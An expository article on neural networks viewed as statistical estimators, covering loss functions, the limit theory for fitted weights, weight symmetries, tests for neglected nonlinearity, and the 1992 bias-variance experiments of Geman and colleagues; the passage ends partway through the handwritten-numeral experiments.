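# Neural networks as statistical estimators: fitting, generalisation, and what this explains about trained networks

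## What it means to call a neural network an estimator

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets those weights using examples, such as photographs with labels or loan applications with a record of who repaid. Statisticians have long called this kind of work estimation, which means using a limited sample to guess at something unknown. From the late 1980s, several researchers argued that neural network training is a case of estimation, and that a large body of existing statistical theory therefore applies to it.

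White (1989), in *Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, started from the premise that the procedures for training networks are "inherently statistical techniques". An econometrician, he drew on statistics, econometrics and optimisation theory for results about the strengths and weaknesses of different training methods. Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992), in *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, also treated training as statistical, and argued from the known limits of flexible statistical methods that the networks of the day were largely inadequate for hard problems in machine perception. Cheng and Titterington (1994) wrote *Neural Networks* to show statisticians what the new field contained and to encourage joint research.

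Much of the translation between the two vocabularies came from Warren Sarle of the software company SAS Institute. In *Neural Networks and Statistical Models*, Sarle (1994) complained that network researchers kept reinventing methods that statisticians had known for decades. He described the multilayer perceptron, the most common network of the time, as "nothing more than" a nonlinear model for regression and classification. He also maintained an FAQ for an internet discussion group, and in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 1 of 7*, Sarle (2002) matched many neural network terms with their statistical equivalents.

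| Neural network term | Statistical term |
|---|---|
| Training, learning | Estimation, fitting |
| Weights | Parameters |
| Learning to generalise from noisy data | Statistical inference |
| Training, validation and test data together | Sample |
| No settled term | Population (all the cases to which the network should generalise) |

### A function with adjustable weights

*Neural Networks* (Bishop, 1996) introduces networks through curve fitting. A polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … maps one number to another, and its coefficients determine the shape of the curve. Similarly, a network maps a list of d input numbers, x, to an output that depends on all its weights, w. It is a function f(x; w), which gives a definite output for every x once w is fixed.

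In a feedforward network, values pass from the inputs to the output without loops. With one layer of hidden units between the two, the function is

f(x; w) = v₀ + Σⱼ vⱼ g(uⱼ₀ + Σᵢ uⱼᵢxᵢ),

where i runs over the inputs, j runs over the hidden units, and w consists of all the u's and v's. Each hidden unit forms a weighted sum of the inputs, adds a constant and passes the total through an activation function g, often the S-shaped curve g(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ). The output is a weighted sum of the hidden units plus another constant. If g were a straight line, the whole expression would collapse into a linear function and the hidden units would add nothing.

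A polynomial in several variables is also a weighted sum of building blocks, but its blocks (x₁, x₁x₂, x₁x₂x₃ and so on) are the same for every problem, and their number grows very fast. A cubic polynomial in 100 inputs has 176,851 coefficients. A network with the same inputs and ten hidden units has 1,021 weights, because training shapes its blocks to suit the data. Bishop points out that statisticians already had models of this sort, such as projection pursuit regression, which has almost the same form as a network with one hidden layer.

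### The sample, the loss and two kinds of error

Suppose that input-output pairs (x, y) come from an unknown probability distribution P. In the loan example, x holds the applicant's income, debts and other details, and y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if they default. The training set D = {(x₁, y₁), …, (x_N, y_N)} is a random sample from P, and theorists usually assume that each pair is independent of the others.

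A loss function L(y, p) measures how bad the output p is when the correct value is y. Squared-error loss is (y − p)². Training error is the average loss over the training set,

(1/N) Σₙ L(yₙ, f(xₙ; w)),

and generalisation error is the expected loss on a new pair from the same source,

E[L(y, f(x; w))].

A training algorithm can compute training error directly. Generalisation error depends on P, which nobody knows, so researchers estimate it with a test set kept out of training. Sarle stresses that this estimate is unbiased only if nobody uses the test set to choose between networks, because the chosen network's low test error would then be partly luck.

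Low training error alone is of little value, because a look-up table that stores every training pair also achieves it, with less computation. Sarle (2002) warns in *comp.ai.neural-nets FAQ, Part 2 of 7* that minimising training error can produce poor generalisation when there are few training cases relative to the network's complexity. A common remedy is to minimise training error plus a penalty, for instance on the sum of the squared weights.

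Good generalisation also depends on the problem and the training data. *Neural Network FAQ, part 3 of 7* (Sarle, 2001) gives three conditions that are typically necessary but not sufficient. The inputs must contain enough information about the output, a small change in the inputs should mostly produce a small change in the output, and the training cases must be a large and representative part of the population. When all three hold, a typical new case is close to some of the training cases, and its correct output is close to theirs.

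### The estimator is the whole procedure

An estimator is a rule that turns a data set D into a guess at an unknown quantity or function. The sample mean, for example, is the sum of the observations divided by their number. For a neural network, the rule is the entire training procedure, including the architecture, the loss, the starting weights, the algorithm that adjusts them and the decision when to stop. This procedure turns D into a set of weights w(D), which define the fitted function f(x; w(D)).

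Because the sample D is random, the fitted function is random too. Training on a fresh sample from the same source would give different weights and a somewhat different function. Most procedures also start from random weights, so two runs on identical data can differ. A trained network is therefore one draw from the distribution of networks that the procedure could have produced, and statistical theory describes the average and spread of that distribution.

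Statisticians often use a narrower definition of a method, based on its result. As Sarle explains, an arithmetic mean is an arithmetic mean whether it comes from the usual formula or from a tiny neural network. By the same logic, backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to change each weight) and faster numerical methods are different algorithms for one statistical model, whereas changing the loss function changes the estimation method. This distinction is clear when all the algorithms reach the same minimum, but in network training they may reach different minima, and practitioners may stop before reaching any. Geman and colleagues noted that incomplete minimisation may itself stabilise the fit of a large network, which is a reason to count the algorithm as part of the estimator.

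### Why the best answer is 0.7

Suppose an input occurs ten times in the training set, seven times with label 1 and three times with label 0. The network can give only one output p for it. Under squared error, the total loss is 7(1 − p)² + 3p². This is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 2.1, compared with 2.5 at p = 0.5 and 3 at p = 1.

Cross-entropy, a common loss for classification, is −ln p when the label is 1 and −ln(1 − p) when it is 0. For seven 1s and three 0s, the total is −7 ln p − 3 ln(1 − p), which is again lowest at p = 0.7. Absolute error instead totals 7(1 − p) + 3p, which is lowest at p = 1, the median label. Counting mistakes, with 0.5 as the dividing line, gives a total of three for every p above 0.5, so 0.7 and 0.99 score the same.

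The result for squared error is general. The regression function E[y|x] is the average output among all cases in the population that have input x. For any function f, Geman and colleagues write y − f(x) as the sum of y − E[y|x] and E[y|x] − f(x), and then take the expected square:

E[(y − f(x))² | x] = E[(y − E[y|x])² | x] + (E[y|x] − f(x))².

The cross term vanishes because y − E[y|x] averages to zero at any fixed x. The first term on the right is the variance of y at that input, which does not depend on f. The second term is zero exactly when f(x) = E[y|x]. The regression function is therefore the best predictor under squared error, and the noise in y sets a minimum expected error that more data cannot reduce. If label 1 has probability 0.7 and label 0 has probability 0.3, that minimum is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

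For a label that is always 0 or 1, the mean equals the probability of a 1, so the regression function is the class probability P(y = 1|x). This probability also minimises expected cross-entropy. If the true probability is q and the predicted probability is p, the expected loss is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is smallest at p = q. With several classes, a network can have one output per class, each approximating the probability of its class. When the input determines the label, as when y records whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, the regression function equals the correct label.

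Sarle argues that neural networks need assumptions about noise just as statistical models do, contrary to a common belief. Minimising squared error amounts to maximum likelihood (choosing the weights that make the observed data most probable) when the noise is normal, independent and has the same variance for every case. Minimising cross-entropy is also maximum likelihood for 0/1 labels that behave like tosses of a weighted coin. The derivation above did not assume normal noise, though, so the target of squared error is still E[y|x] without it. Violating the noise assumptions makes the fit less efficient. If some cases are noisier than others, giving the noisier ones less weight can make better use of the same data.

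Estimating a probability is also a separate step from deciding how to act on it. Bishop illustrates this with medical screening, where classing a tumour as normal may do far more harm than the opposite mistake. A doctor might therefore reasonably act on a probability of cancer well below one half.

These results describe the best function for the population, but a network is trained only on a sample. In most real data sets, the same exact input rarely occurs ten times. If every input occurs once, a sufficiently flexible network can reach zero training error by reproducing each label, so its output at those points will be 0 or 1. To output a value near 0.7, it has to pool evidence from neighbouring cases. Sarle therefore attaches conditions to the result: a large and representative training set, a function that the type of network can learn, and suitable control of the network's complexity.

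### How much to assume in advance

A parametric estimator begins with the assumption that the unknown function has a particular form with a few unknown parameters. Geman and colleagues give the example of a logit model for loans, in which the log-odds of repayment are a linear function of some twenty facts about the applicant. If the assumption is right, a modest sample is enough. If it is wrong, the model is misspecified, meaning its family of functions does not contain the true one. More data will then typically bring the estimate closer to the best approximation within the family, but will not remove the remaining error.

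A nonparametric estimator has no such restriction. The k-nearest-neighbour rule, for example, keeps the whole training set and predicts the output for a new case by averaging the outputs of the k most similar stored cases. Nonparametric estimators can be consistent for essentially any regression function, meaning that their estimates converge to it as the sample grows without limit. But they may need very many examples to give even a rough approximation. With a finite training set, a parametric estimator can do better even when the true function lies outside its family.

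A network with a fixed number of hidden units is parametric in this sense, because it cannot represent some regression functions, whatever its weights. It becomes a consistent nonparametric method if its designer adds hidden units at a suitable rate as the training set grows, and if training finds the minimum. Geman and colleagues call the second assumption optimistic. They regard the distinction between parametric and nonparametric methods as somewhat artificial for any single data set.

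An estimator's expected squared distance from the regression function is the sum of its squared bias and its variance. Bias is the difference between the average fit over many possible training sets and the regression function. Variance is how much the fitted function changes from one training set, or one random initialisation, to another. An estimator that returns the same curve whatever the data has no variance but probably a large bias. One that joins noisy data points with straight lines is correct on average at those points, but it has high variance because it reproduces all the noise.

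The word "bias" has other meanings in the same literature. When Geman and colleagues conclude that complex tasks require "carefully designed biases" in a machine's architecture, they mean inductive bias, a learner's preference for some functions, such as smooth ones, over others before it has any data. Unlike inductive bias, statistical bias depends on the problem as well as the learner. The logit model always favours linear log-odds, but it is statistically biased only where repayment follows some other pattern. A well-chosen inductive bias can reduce variance while adding little statistical bias.

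The "bias" of a unit is a different quantity, the constant v₀ or uⱼ₀ in the network formula, which corresponds to the intercept of a regression line.

### Prediction and internal computation

Statisticians define a method by its results, so the same theorem can cover procedures that work in quite different ways. Geman and colleagues list nearest-neighbour rules, decision trees and feedforward networks as techniques that can yield consistent estimators. With enough data, a nearest-neighbour rule and a network could both output about 0.7 for the input in the example. The nearest-neighbour rule would retrieve stored cases and average them. The network has no stored cases and computes the number from its weights, through steps that the theorem does not describe.

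Explaining why a trained network predicts well on new data is therefore different from explaining its mechanism, meaning what each hidden unit responds to and how the later layers combine the results. How well the network predicts depends on the source, the sample and the training procedure. Bishop considered the "black box" stigma of neural networks largely unjustified, and he could show what the outputs mean and how to choose a loss, but those results do not identify what a particular hidden unit computes in a given network. A full account of the mechanism would give the network's output for every possible input, but it would not determine the generalisation error, which also depends on which inputs the source supplies and which outputs it pairs with them.

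## What the trained weights estimate

In a conventional regression, each coefficient estimates a specific quantity. When a lender fits a logit model to its loan records, the coefficient on income estimates how much the log-odds of repayment change with each extra unit of income, and the software reports a standard error for that estimate. A network's weights are also fitted coefficients. White worked out what they estimate, and how precisely, for a network whose architecture stays fixed as the sample grows.

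### The best weights for a fixed architecture

Let w* be the weights with the lowest expected loss in the population:

w* = the w that minimises E[L(y, f(x; w))].

Let ŵ be the weights with the lowest training error on a sample of N pairs. These weights vary from one training set to another, whereas w* depends only on the population, the architecture and the loss. White's first result is that ŵ converges to w* as N grows. This holds even if the network cannot represent the regression function, in which case w* is still well defined as the best available setting. Kuan points out in *Artificial Neural Networks* that, under squared error, f(x; w*) is the network of that architecture with the smallest mean squared distance from E[y|x].

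In *Neural Networks. A General Framework for Non-Linear Function Approximation*, Fischer (2006) calls a network with a fixed number of hidden units "inherently misspecified". Kuan recommends networks to economists partly because they avoid misspecification, but networks do so only if their number of hidden units can grow without limit.

When a model is misspecified, its best-fitting coefficients can depend on the distribution of the inputs. Suppose that y = x² with no noise and that the model is a + bx, which is a network with no hidden units. The best slope under squared error is the covariance of x and x² divided by the variance of x. If x is uniform from 0 to 1, the covariance is 1/4 − (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/12 and the variance is also 1/12, so the slope is 1. The line must pass through the point of averages (1/2, 1/3), so it is x − 1/6. If x is uniform from 0 to 2, the covariance is 2/3 and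 the variance is 1/3, so the best line is 2x − 2/3.

The relation between x and y is the same in both cases, but both coefficients have changed because they depend on the input distribution as well as the function. On average, x does have twice the effect in the second population, since the gradient of x² averages 1 over the shorter interval and 2 over the longer one. This doesn't mean that a different law connects x and y. The fitted coefficients are also a poor guide outside the range of the data. At x = 2, the first line gives about 1.83, when the correct value is 4. If the model also had an x² term, the best coefficients would be 0, 0 and 1 on both intervals.

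Likewise, when a network is too small or the wrong shape for its task, its best weights can differ between two training populations even if the regression function is the same. Fischer adds that w* also depends on the choice of loss, and that the training pairs must come from the environment in which the network will operate.

### How the weights vary between samples

White's second result describes the spread of ŵ around w* in large samples:

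√N(ŵ − w*) → Normal(0, A⁻¹BA⁻¹).

The arrow means that the distribution of the left-hand side approaches a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix A⁻¹BA⁻¹. The matrices A and B have one row and one column for each weight:

A = E[∇²L(y, f(x; w*))],

B = E[∇L(y, f(x; w*)) ∇L(y, f(x; w*))ᵀ].

Here ∇L is the list of first derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and ∇²L is the matrix of second derivatives. A is therefore the curvature of the expected loss at its minimum. B is the covariance matrix of the gradient for a single case, since the gradient averages to zero at w*.

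The formula follows from a short calculation. At ŵ, the average gradient over the training set is zero. Close to w*, that average gradient is roughly its value at w* plus A(ŵ − w*). Setting the total to zero and rearranging gives

√N(ŵ − w*) ≈ −A⁻¹ × (1/√N) Σₙ ∇L(yₙ, f(xₙ; w*)).

By the central limit theorem, the scaled sum of gradients is approximately normal with covariance B. Multiplying this sum by A⁻¹ changes the covariance to A⁻¹BA⁻¹, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance because B sits between two copies of A⁻¹.

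If the model is correctly specified and the noise has the same variance σ² for every case, the sandwich reduces under squared error to σ²G⁻¹, where G = E[∇f ∇fᵀ] and ∇f is the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights. Most regression software uses this formula for standard errors, but it can be wrong under misspecification. For the line fitted to x² on the interval from 0 to 1, the mean squared error is 1/180, and the usual formula gives the slope a variance of 1/(15N). The sandwich gives 11/(105N), because the errors are largest at the ends of the interval, where they affect the slope most. With 100 cases, the standard error is about 0.032, but the usual formula gives 0.026. The data contain no noise, so the slope varies only because different samples contain different values of x.

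### The conditions

Rynkiewicz (2008), in *Estimation and Test for Multidimensional Regression Models*, sets out explicit conditions for consistency and a normal limit when the model is correctly specified. Adapted to a model that may be misspecified, the full set is as follows:

- The training pairs are independent draws from a single distribution. (Similar results hold for time series in which distant observations are nearly independent.)
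- The architecture does not change as N grows.
- The weights lie in a closed and bounded set, and w* is inside this set and not on its edge.
- No other setting in the set has an expected loss as low as that of w*.
- The loss is a continuous function of the weights, and a quantity with a finite expectation bounds it over the whole set. This makes training error approach expected loss for all weights at once.
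- For the normal limit, the loss is also smooth in the weights, its gradient has a finite variance, and similar bounds hold for its second and third derivatives.
- A has an inverse, so the expected loss curves upwards in every direction from w*.
- Training finds ŵ, or weights so close to it that the difference is negligible beside 1/√N.

Most of these conditions are mild for a small network with smooth activation functions. Rynkiewicz notes that a computer's finite numerical precision bounds the weights anyway. He adds that for networks of tanh units, the bounds on the function and its derivatives hold if the inputs have finite third moments. (Tanh is an S-shaped curve like the logistic, but it runs from −1 to 1.) Rectified linear units, now common, have a corner in their graph, so they do not meet the smoothness condition as stated.

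The last condition is much harder to meet. Kuan warns that no available method guarantees the global minimum of training error, and regards this as a serious problem because networks have so many weights. Rynkiewicz started each fit from 20 random sets of weights and kept the best result, to try to avoid poor local minima.

Many algorithms update the weights after each case by the gradient times a small number, the learning rate. According to Kuan, White proved consistency and a normal limit for this procedure also, provided that the learning rates have an infinite sum and their squares have a finite sum. A rate of 1/t at step t meets both conditions. The weights can then move any distance, but the updates eventually become small enough for them to settle.

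With a constant learning rate, the weights never settle on fixed values. Mukherjee and Fine (1994), in *Asymptotics of Gradient-based Neural Network Training Algorithms*, studied this case with an endless supply of new data. They found that the weights approach a stable distribution around the best setting, and that each weight's variance is roughly μσ²/2, where μ is the learning rate and σ² the noise variance. Lowering the learning rate reduces this spread, but adding data does not. The distribution is not normal in general. In simulations of a network with one weight, with runs of up to 810,000 steps, all eight cases passed an overall test of normality, but only four passed separate tests of both skewness and kurtosis (the heaviness of the tails). Mukherjee and Fine concluded that a normal distribution is a good approximation at low learning rates.

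The uniqueness condition is usually false for networks, but local uniqueness is enough. If several isolated settings tie for the lowest expected loss, the limit law still describes how ŵ varies around whichever one training approaches. The law fails when the tied settings form a continuous line or surface, because the expected loss then has no curvature along it and A has no inverse. Singular learning theory replaces the limit law in such cases.

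### Testing for a neglected hidden unit

The failure occurs in a very ordinary task, deciding whether a network needs another hidden unit. Take a model with a linear part and one hidden unit:

f(x) = a + bᵀx + v g(uᵀx).

If the regression function is linear, the extra hidden unit is unnecessary and the best value of its output weight v is zero. The unit then contributes nothing to the output, so every value of the input weights u gives the same predictions and no single value is best. As a result, A has no inverse, and the standard error of v has no justification. The obvious test for whether the unit is needed compares the estimate of v with this standard error. To set the threshold for that test, an analyst has to assume that the unit is unnecessary, which is the case where the standard error is unjustified.

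Cho, Ishida and White (2011), in *Revisiting Tests for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, describe a second way for the problem to arise. The model is also linear if u is zero, because the hidden unit then outputs the constant g(0) for every case. The data then determine only the sum a + v g(0), not a and v separately. They call the two cases together a "twofold identification problem" and observe that most earlier tests dealt with only one of them.

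White's own test avoids estimating u. Lee, White and Granger (1993), in *Testing for neglected nonlinearity in time series models*, implemented it in the following steps:

1. Fit a linear regression of y on x and keep the residuals.
2. Choose the input weights of several hidden units at random, without looking at the data. Lee and colleagues rescaled the variables to lie between 0 and 1, and drew 10 or 20 sets of weights uniformly between −2 and 2.
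3. Calculate the output of each of these units for every case. The outputs are strongly correlated with one another and with x, so replace them with two or three of their principal components (weighted sums that capture most of their variation).
4. Regress the residuals on these components and x, and multiply the resulting R² by N.

If the regression function is linear, the residuals have no systematic relation to any function of x, and NR² approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are components. A large value is evidence that hidden units would improve the fit. For two components, the 5% threshold is 5.99. In simulations with a linear model, the correct threshold was 5.52 for samples of 50 and 5.58 for samples of 100, so a test using 5.99 would reject the linear model slightly less than 5% of the time. Lee and colleagues compared the test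 with several alternatives on linear and nonlinear artificial series and found that it had good power.

Random weights simplify the calculation, but the result depends partly on the draw. Two analysts with the same data can get different answers, and with an unlucky draw the test can miss a nonlinear pattern that it would detect with another. Lee, Xi and Zhang (2013), in *Testing for Neglected Nonlinearity Using Artificial Neural Networks*, revisited this problem and considered tests with many more random units.

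Cho and colleagues instead let u vary and use the value that reduces the squared error most. If u were chosen in advance and the noise variance were constant, the improvement would follow a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The largest improvement over all possible u tends to be bigger. In large samples it behaves like the maximum of a squared Gaussian process, a random function whose values at different u are correlated. The correlations depend on the distribution of the inputs, so no single table of thresholds works for all data sets. They proved, under stronger conditions than earlier authors had required, that the distribution of this maximum covers both halves of the identification problem. Their simulations showed that some standard activation functions violate these conditions and can produce misleading results.

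A third approach replaces the extra unit with a polynomial. In *Statistical Methods for Modelling Neural Networks*, Medeiros and Teräsvirta (2001) expand the unit as a Taylor series around the point where it has no effect, then test whether products of two or three inputs help explain the residuals. The test statistic has an ordinary chi-squared distribution, but the expansion discards information about the shape of the unit, and ten inputs already produce 275 products. They build a network by adding one unit at a time until the test no longer rejects the current network. At each stage they assume that the previous decisions were correct, and they acknowledge that their reported standard errors therefore understate the uncertainty.

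Rejection by any of these tests means that the smaller model's residuals still contain some predictable structure. Many different hidden units might capture that structure, so the tests don't identify what the missing unit should compute.

Superfluous units cause the same problem outside formal testing. If two hidden units have identical input weights, the output depends only on the sum of their output weights, so the individual values can vary along a line without changing the output. Fukumizu and Amari (1999) proved that every critical point (a setting of the weights at which the gradient is zero) of a network with one hidden layer gives rise to lines of critical points when a hidden unit is added.

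### Equivalent weight settings

A network without superfluous units still has many weight settings that give the same function, though these are isolated from one another. Because tanh(−a) = −tanh(a), 3 tanh(2x − 1) and −3 tanh(−2x + 1) are the same function. Reversing the signs of a tanh unit's input weights, constant and output weight therefore leaves the network's function unchanged. With M hidden units, there are 2^M combinations of such reversals. The units can also be arranged in any of M! orders, because the output is a sum. One function therefore has M! × 2^M weight settings, which is 120 × 32 = 3,840 for five units and about 3.7 billion for ten.

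A network of logistic units has as many equivalent weight settings as a tanh network of the same size. Since g(−a) = 1 − g(a), reversing a logistic unit also requires adjusting the output constant. Rynkiewicz relies on a 1992 theorem by Héctor Sussmann, which states that the transformations that leave a tanh network's output unchanged form a finite group. This holds only if the network has no superfluous units, such as those with a zero output weight.

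The equivalents are isolated, so the limit law still applies around each of them separately. But they do rule out some common ways of reading weights. The statement "hidden unit 3 has a positive weight on income" has no meaning by itself, because one equivalent network has a negative weight there and another has that unit in position 5. Averaging weights over several training runs is also unsafe. Averaging the two settings in the example above, (3, 2, −1) and (−3, −2, 1), gives a unit with all its weights at zero.

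An analyst can remove the ambiguity by convention. Medeiros and Teräsvirta order the units by, for example, their output weights, and require the first input weight of each unit to be positive. This makes w* unique if there are no superfluous units. But if two units have similar output weights, a small change in the sample can reverse their order, and the same number would then refer to different units in different fits. Even under the convention, w* still depends on the architecture and the input distribution. For example, adding one unit to a misspecified network can change the best weights of all the other units.

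To compare two loss functions, Rynkiewicz simulated 100 time series of 1,000 observations each from a known network with two inputs, three hidden units and two outputs, then fitted a network of the same size to each series. Although the correct weights were known, Rynkiewicz judged it almost impossible to compare networks through their weights, even after allowing for permutations. Rynkiewicz instead compared the estimated noise variances and covariance, which on average were within 2% of the correct values for both loss functions.

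Any quantity that is the same for all equivalent settings avoids the difficulty. The function f(x; w*) is one, and so are its predictions, the differences between them and its derivatives with respect to the inputs. For a network with one hidden layer, the derivative with respect to input i is

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σⱼ vⱼuⱼᵢ g′(aⱼ),

where aⱼ is the total that enters unit j. Reversing a tanh unit changes the sign of both vⱼ and uⱼᵢ and leaves g′(aⱼ) as it was, so the product is unaffected. Reordering the units only reorders the sum.

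Even the best-fitting function may not be unique when the model is misspecified. A single tanh unit plus a constant can only rise or only fall as x increases. If y = x² and x is uniform from −1 to 1, the best such curve follows the rise on one side and is too flat on the other, and its mirror image has the same expected loss. Training may produce either, depending on the sample and the starting weights. Solutions with different weights may therefore compute the same function or different ones. A similar ambiguity arises for circuits, where researchers may find several that account equally well for one behaviour.

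### Inference about the function

Where the limit law holds, it also gives standard errors for quantities that do have a clear meaning. If h(w) is a smooth function of the weights, such as the prediction for one applicant, its variance in large samples is approximately

(1/N) ∇hᵀ A⁻¹BA⁻¹ ∇h,

where ∇h is the gradient of h at w*. The answer is the same for every equivalent setting.

Fischer recommends an alternative, the bootstrap of pairs, which does not rely on a large-sample formula. The analyst draws N pairs from the training set with replacement, trains a network on them, and repeats this many times. The variation in a prediction across these networks estimates its variation across real samples, and Fischer notes that this estimate can be trustworthy even if the model is wrong. The method suits predictions and derivatives better than weights, because the retrained networks can arrive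 at equivalent settings whose weights differ in sign and order. The spread of a weight would then mix these differences with sampling variation.

Both methods treat the best network of a given size as the target, whereas in later theory the target is often the regression function itself. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2019) explain in *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* that large-sample results are difficult to derive for a network treated as a parametric model, because its weights have no unique values. They instead treat the network as a sieve, a family of functions that becomes richer as the sample grows, and prove that the fitted function is consistent, which doesn't require the individual weights to have true values.

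Horel and Giesecke (2019), in *Significance Tests for Neural Networks*, use the same approach to test whether an input matters. In a linear regression this means testing whether one coefficient is zero, but a network has a separate weight from the input to every hidden unit. Horel and Giesecke work with the derivative of the fitted function instead. Their test statistic is a weighted average of its square,

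∫ (∂f(x)/∂xᵢ)² dμ(x),

where the analyst chooses the weighting μ, for instance to concentrate on the kinds of applicant that a lender sees most. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from cancelling. If y = x² and x is uniform from −1 to 1, the derivative 2x averages zero although x determines y completely, while its square averages 4/3.

To find out how large the statistic would be by chance, Horel and Giesecke let the number of hidden units grow with the sample and study the fitted function as a whole. In large samples, the suitably rescaled function is distributed like the function at which a Gaussian process reaches its maximum. This limit is more complicated than White's normal limit, but it does not require the weights to have a unique best value.

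A significant result for income would mean that the regression function varies with income when the other inputs stay the same. It would not show that raising an applicant's income makes repayment more likely, since income may be correlated with something the lender did not record that affects repayment.

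## Bias and variance in the experiments of 1992

Bias and variance describe what would happen over many training sets, so a researcher cannot observe them directly from one data set and one trained network. Geman and colleagues measured them for nearest-neighbour rules, kernel methods and small neural networks by repeating the whole training procedure, usually 50 or 100 times, on different samples. They then argued that no realistic amount of data would allow general-purpose methods of this kind to learn difficult perceptual tasks.

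### How the error divides

For a fixed input x, let m(x) be the regression function E[y|x]. Let f(x; D) be the output at x after training on D, and let f̄(x) be the average of f(x; D) over all possible training sets of the same size. As derived earlier, the expected squared error of a fitted function at x is the variance of y given x plus (f(x; D) − m(x))². The remaining step is to average that square over training sets.

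Adding and subtracting f̄(x) gives

f(x; D) − m(x) = [f(x; D) − f̄(x)] + [f̄(x) − m(x)].

Squaring the right-hand side produces the square of each bracket and a cross term,

2 [f(x; D) − f̄(x)] [f̄(x) − m(x)].

The bracket f̄(x) − m(x) is the same number for every training set. The bracket f(x; D) − f̄(x) averages to zero, because f̄(x) is by definition the average of f(x; D). The cross term therefore averages to zero as well, which leaves

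E[(y − f(x; D))² | x] = Var(y|x) + (f̄(x) − m(x))² + E_D[(f(x; D) − f̄(x))²].

The expectation on the left is over both the new case and the training set, and E_D is an average over training sets alone. The terms on the right are the noise, the squared bias and the variance. Geman and colleagues call the squared bias "bias", so all the bias values they report are squared.

Suppose the true probability of label 1 at some input is 0.7, as in the earlier example, and only three training sets are possible, all equally likely. The networks trained on them give outputs of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 at that input.

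| Training set | Output | Squared distance from 0.7 | Squared distance from the average output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The average output is 0.5, so the squared bias is (0.5 − 0.7)² = 0.04. The variance is 0.06, and the two add up to the 0.10 in the third column. The cross term is zero because its products, which are proportional to (−0.3)(−0.2), 0 and (0.3)(−0.2), cancel. Adding the noise of 0.21 gives an expected squared error of 0.31 on a new case.

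A procedure that always output 0.5 would have the same bias but no variance, and its expected error would be only 0.25. Training set C happens to give a better answer than 0.5, but someone with only one training set cannot tell whether it is more like A or C.

Random starting weights add a further source of variation. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, divide the variance into two parts:

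Var(f) = E_D[Var over starting weights, for fixed D] + Var_D[average over starting weights].

If two runs on training set A gave 0.1 and 0.3, two on B gave 0.4 and 0.6, and two on C gave 0.7 and 0.9, the starting weights would contribute 0.01 to the variance and the choice of training set 0.06, for a total of 0.07. Geman and colleagues started their networks from random weights and did not separate the two contributions, so their variance figures probably include both.

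The clean division into bias and variance depends on using squared error. Neal and colleagues point out that cross-entropy and the proportion of mistakes do not divide in the same way, although they prove that the classification error in their setting is at most four times the squared error. Reducing the squared error therefore doesn't always reduce the number of mistakes.

### A boundary shaped like a sine wave

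For their first experiments, Geman and colleagues created a task whose regression function they knew exactly. Each input is a point in a rectangle 12 units wide and 3 units high. The curve x₂ = sin(πx₁/2), which completes three full waves across the rectangle, separates the two classes. Points above it are labelled 0.9 and points below it are labelled −0.9. The network's output unit had an S-shaped activation that approaches 1 and −1 without reaching them, so labels of exactly 1 and −1 would have pushed the weights towards infinity.

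In the noisy version, they moved each point to a random position within one unit of its original location before deciding its class, but gave the network the original location. This makes the labels near the curve unreliable and makes the regression function change gradually from −0.9 to 0.9, instead of jumping as it does in the noiseless version.

Each training set had 50 examples of each class. For every method and setting, Geman and colleagues drew 100 independent training sets, fitted a function to each and averaged the 100 functions to estimate f̄(x). They then calculated the squared bias and variance at points throughout the rectangle and averaged the results.

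The k-nearest-neighbour rule shows the tradeoff most simply. If the k neighbours are at fixed positions and the noise in their labels has variance σ², the average of the labels has variance σ²/k. Raising k reduces this variance but introduces bias, because the added neighbours are further from x and may lie on the other side of the curve. In the experiments, squared bias rose and variance fell as k increased. Two or three neighbours gave the lowest error on the noiseless task. Eight or nine were best on the noisy task, where the reduction in variance from averaging more labels outweighs some extra bias.

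The networks had one hidden layer. Training used all 100 examples at each step and ran for 3,000 steps, starting from weights between −0.2 and 0.2. Of the sizes tested, 15 hidden units gave the lowest error on the noiseless task and one hidden unit gave the lowest on the noisy task. A network with one hidden unit can only divide the rectangle with a straight line, so the best network for the noisy data could not represent the sine wave. The average of the more flexible networks was closer to the curve, but individual networks deviated from that average enough to make their expected error higher.

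With five hidden units on the noisy task, the variance was about 0.13 and the squared bias about 0.05, so variance made up more than 70% of the avoidable error. The square root of the variance is about 0.36, a large typical deviation for an output that should lie between −0.9 and 0.9.

Geman and colleagues illustrated this variation with two of the five-unit networks, trained on independent samples. They shaded the rectangle according to each network's output and drew a line where each hidden unit's output is zero. The two pictures differ in both the positions of the lines and the shading. Reordering the hidden units, or reversing the signs of a unit's weights, would leave the set of lines unchanged, so these symmetries do not explain why the lines differ. The average of 100 such networks nevertheless follows the sine wave well, with systematic errors only at the left and right ends and at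 the peaks and valleys.

All of these networks were small for their data. One with 15 hidden units has 61 weights, fewer than the 100 training examples.

### Noisy handwritten numerals

The second set of experiments used 1,200 handwritten numerals that Isabelle Guyon had collected at AT&T Bell Laboratories. Twelve people wrote each digit ten times, following a standard model. Each image was a 16 × 16 grid of black or white pixels. The numerals were fairly easy to recognise, so Geman and colleagues made the task harder by flipping each pixel with probability 0.2. This changed about 51 of the 256 pixels in a typical image, but most of the numerals remained clear to a human reader.

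They reserved 600 images for testing and drew each training set of 200, with 20 of each digit, from the other 600. The network had ten outputs, with a target of 0.9 for the correct digit and −0.9 for the other nine. The reported error is the sum of the squared errors over all ten outputs. An error of 1 corresponds roughly to 20% of numerals misclassified, and an error of 2 to 40%. A network that always gave the average target, whatever the image, would have an error of about 2.9.

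The researchers did not know the regression function and used the correct label in its place, so any real ambiguity in the images counts as bias. Two training sets drawn from the same 600 images share about 67 examples on average, which makes the fitted functions more alike than they would be with fresh data. If the estimator were a simple average, this overlap would reduce the measured variance by about a third. The test images came from the same 12 writers, so the results do not show how well the methods would work on other people's handwriting.

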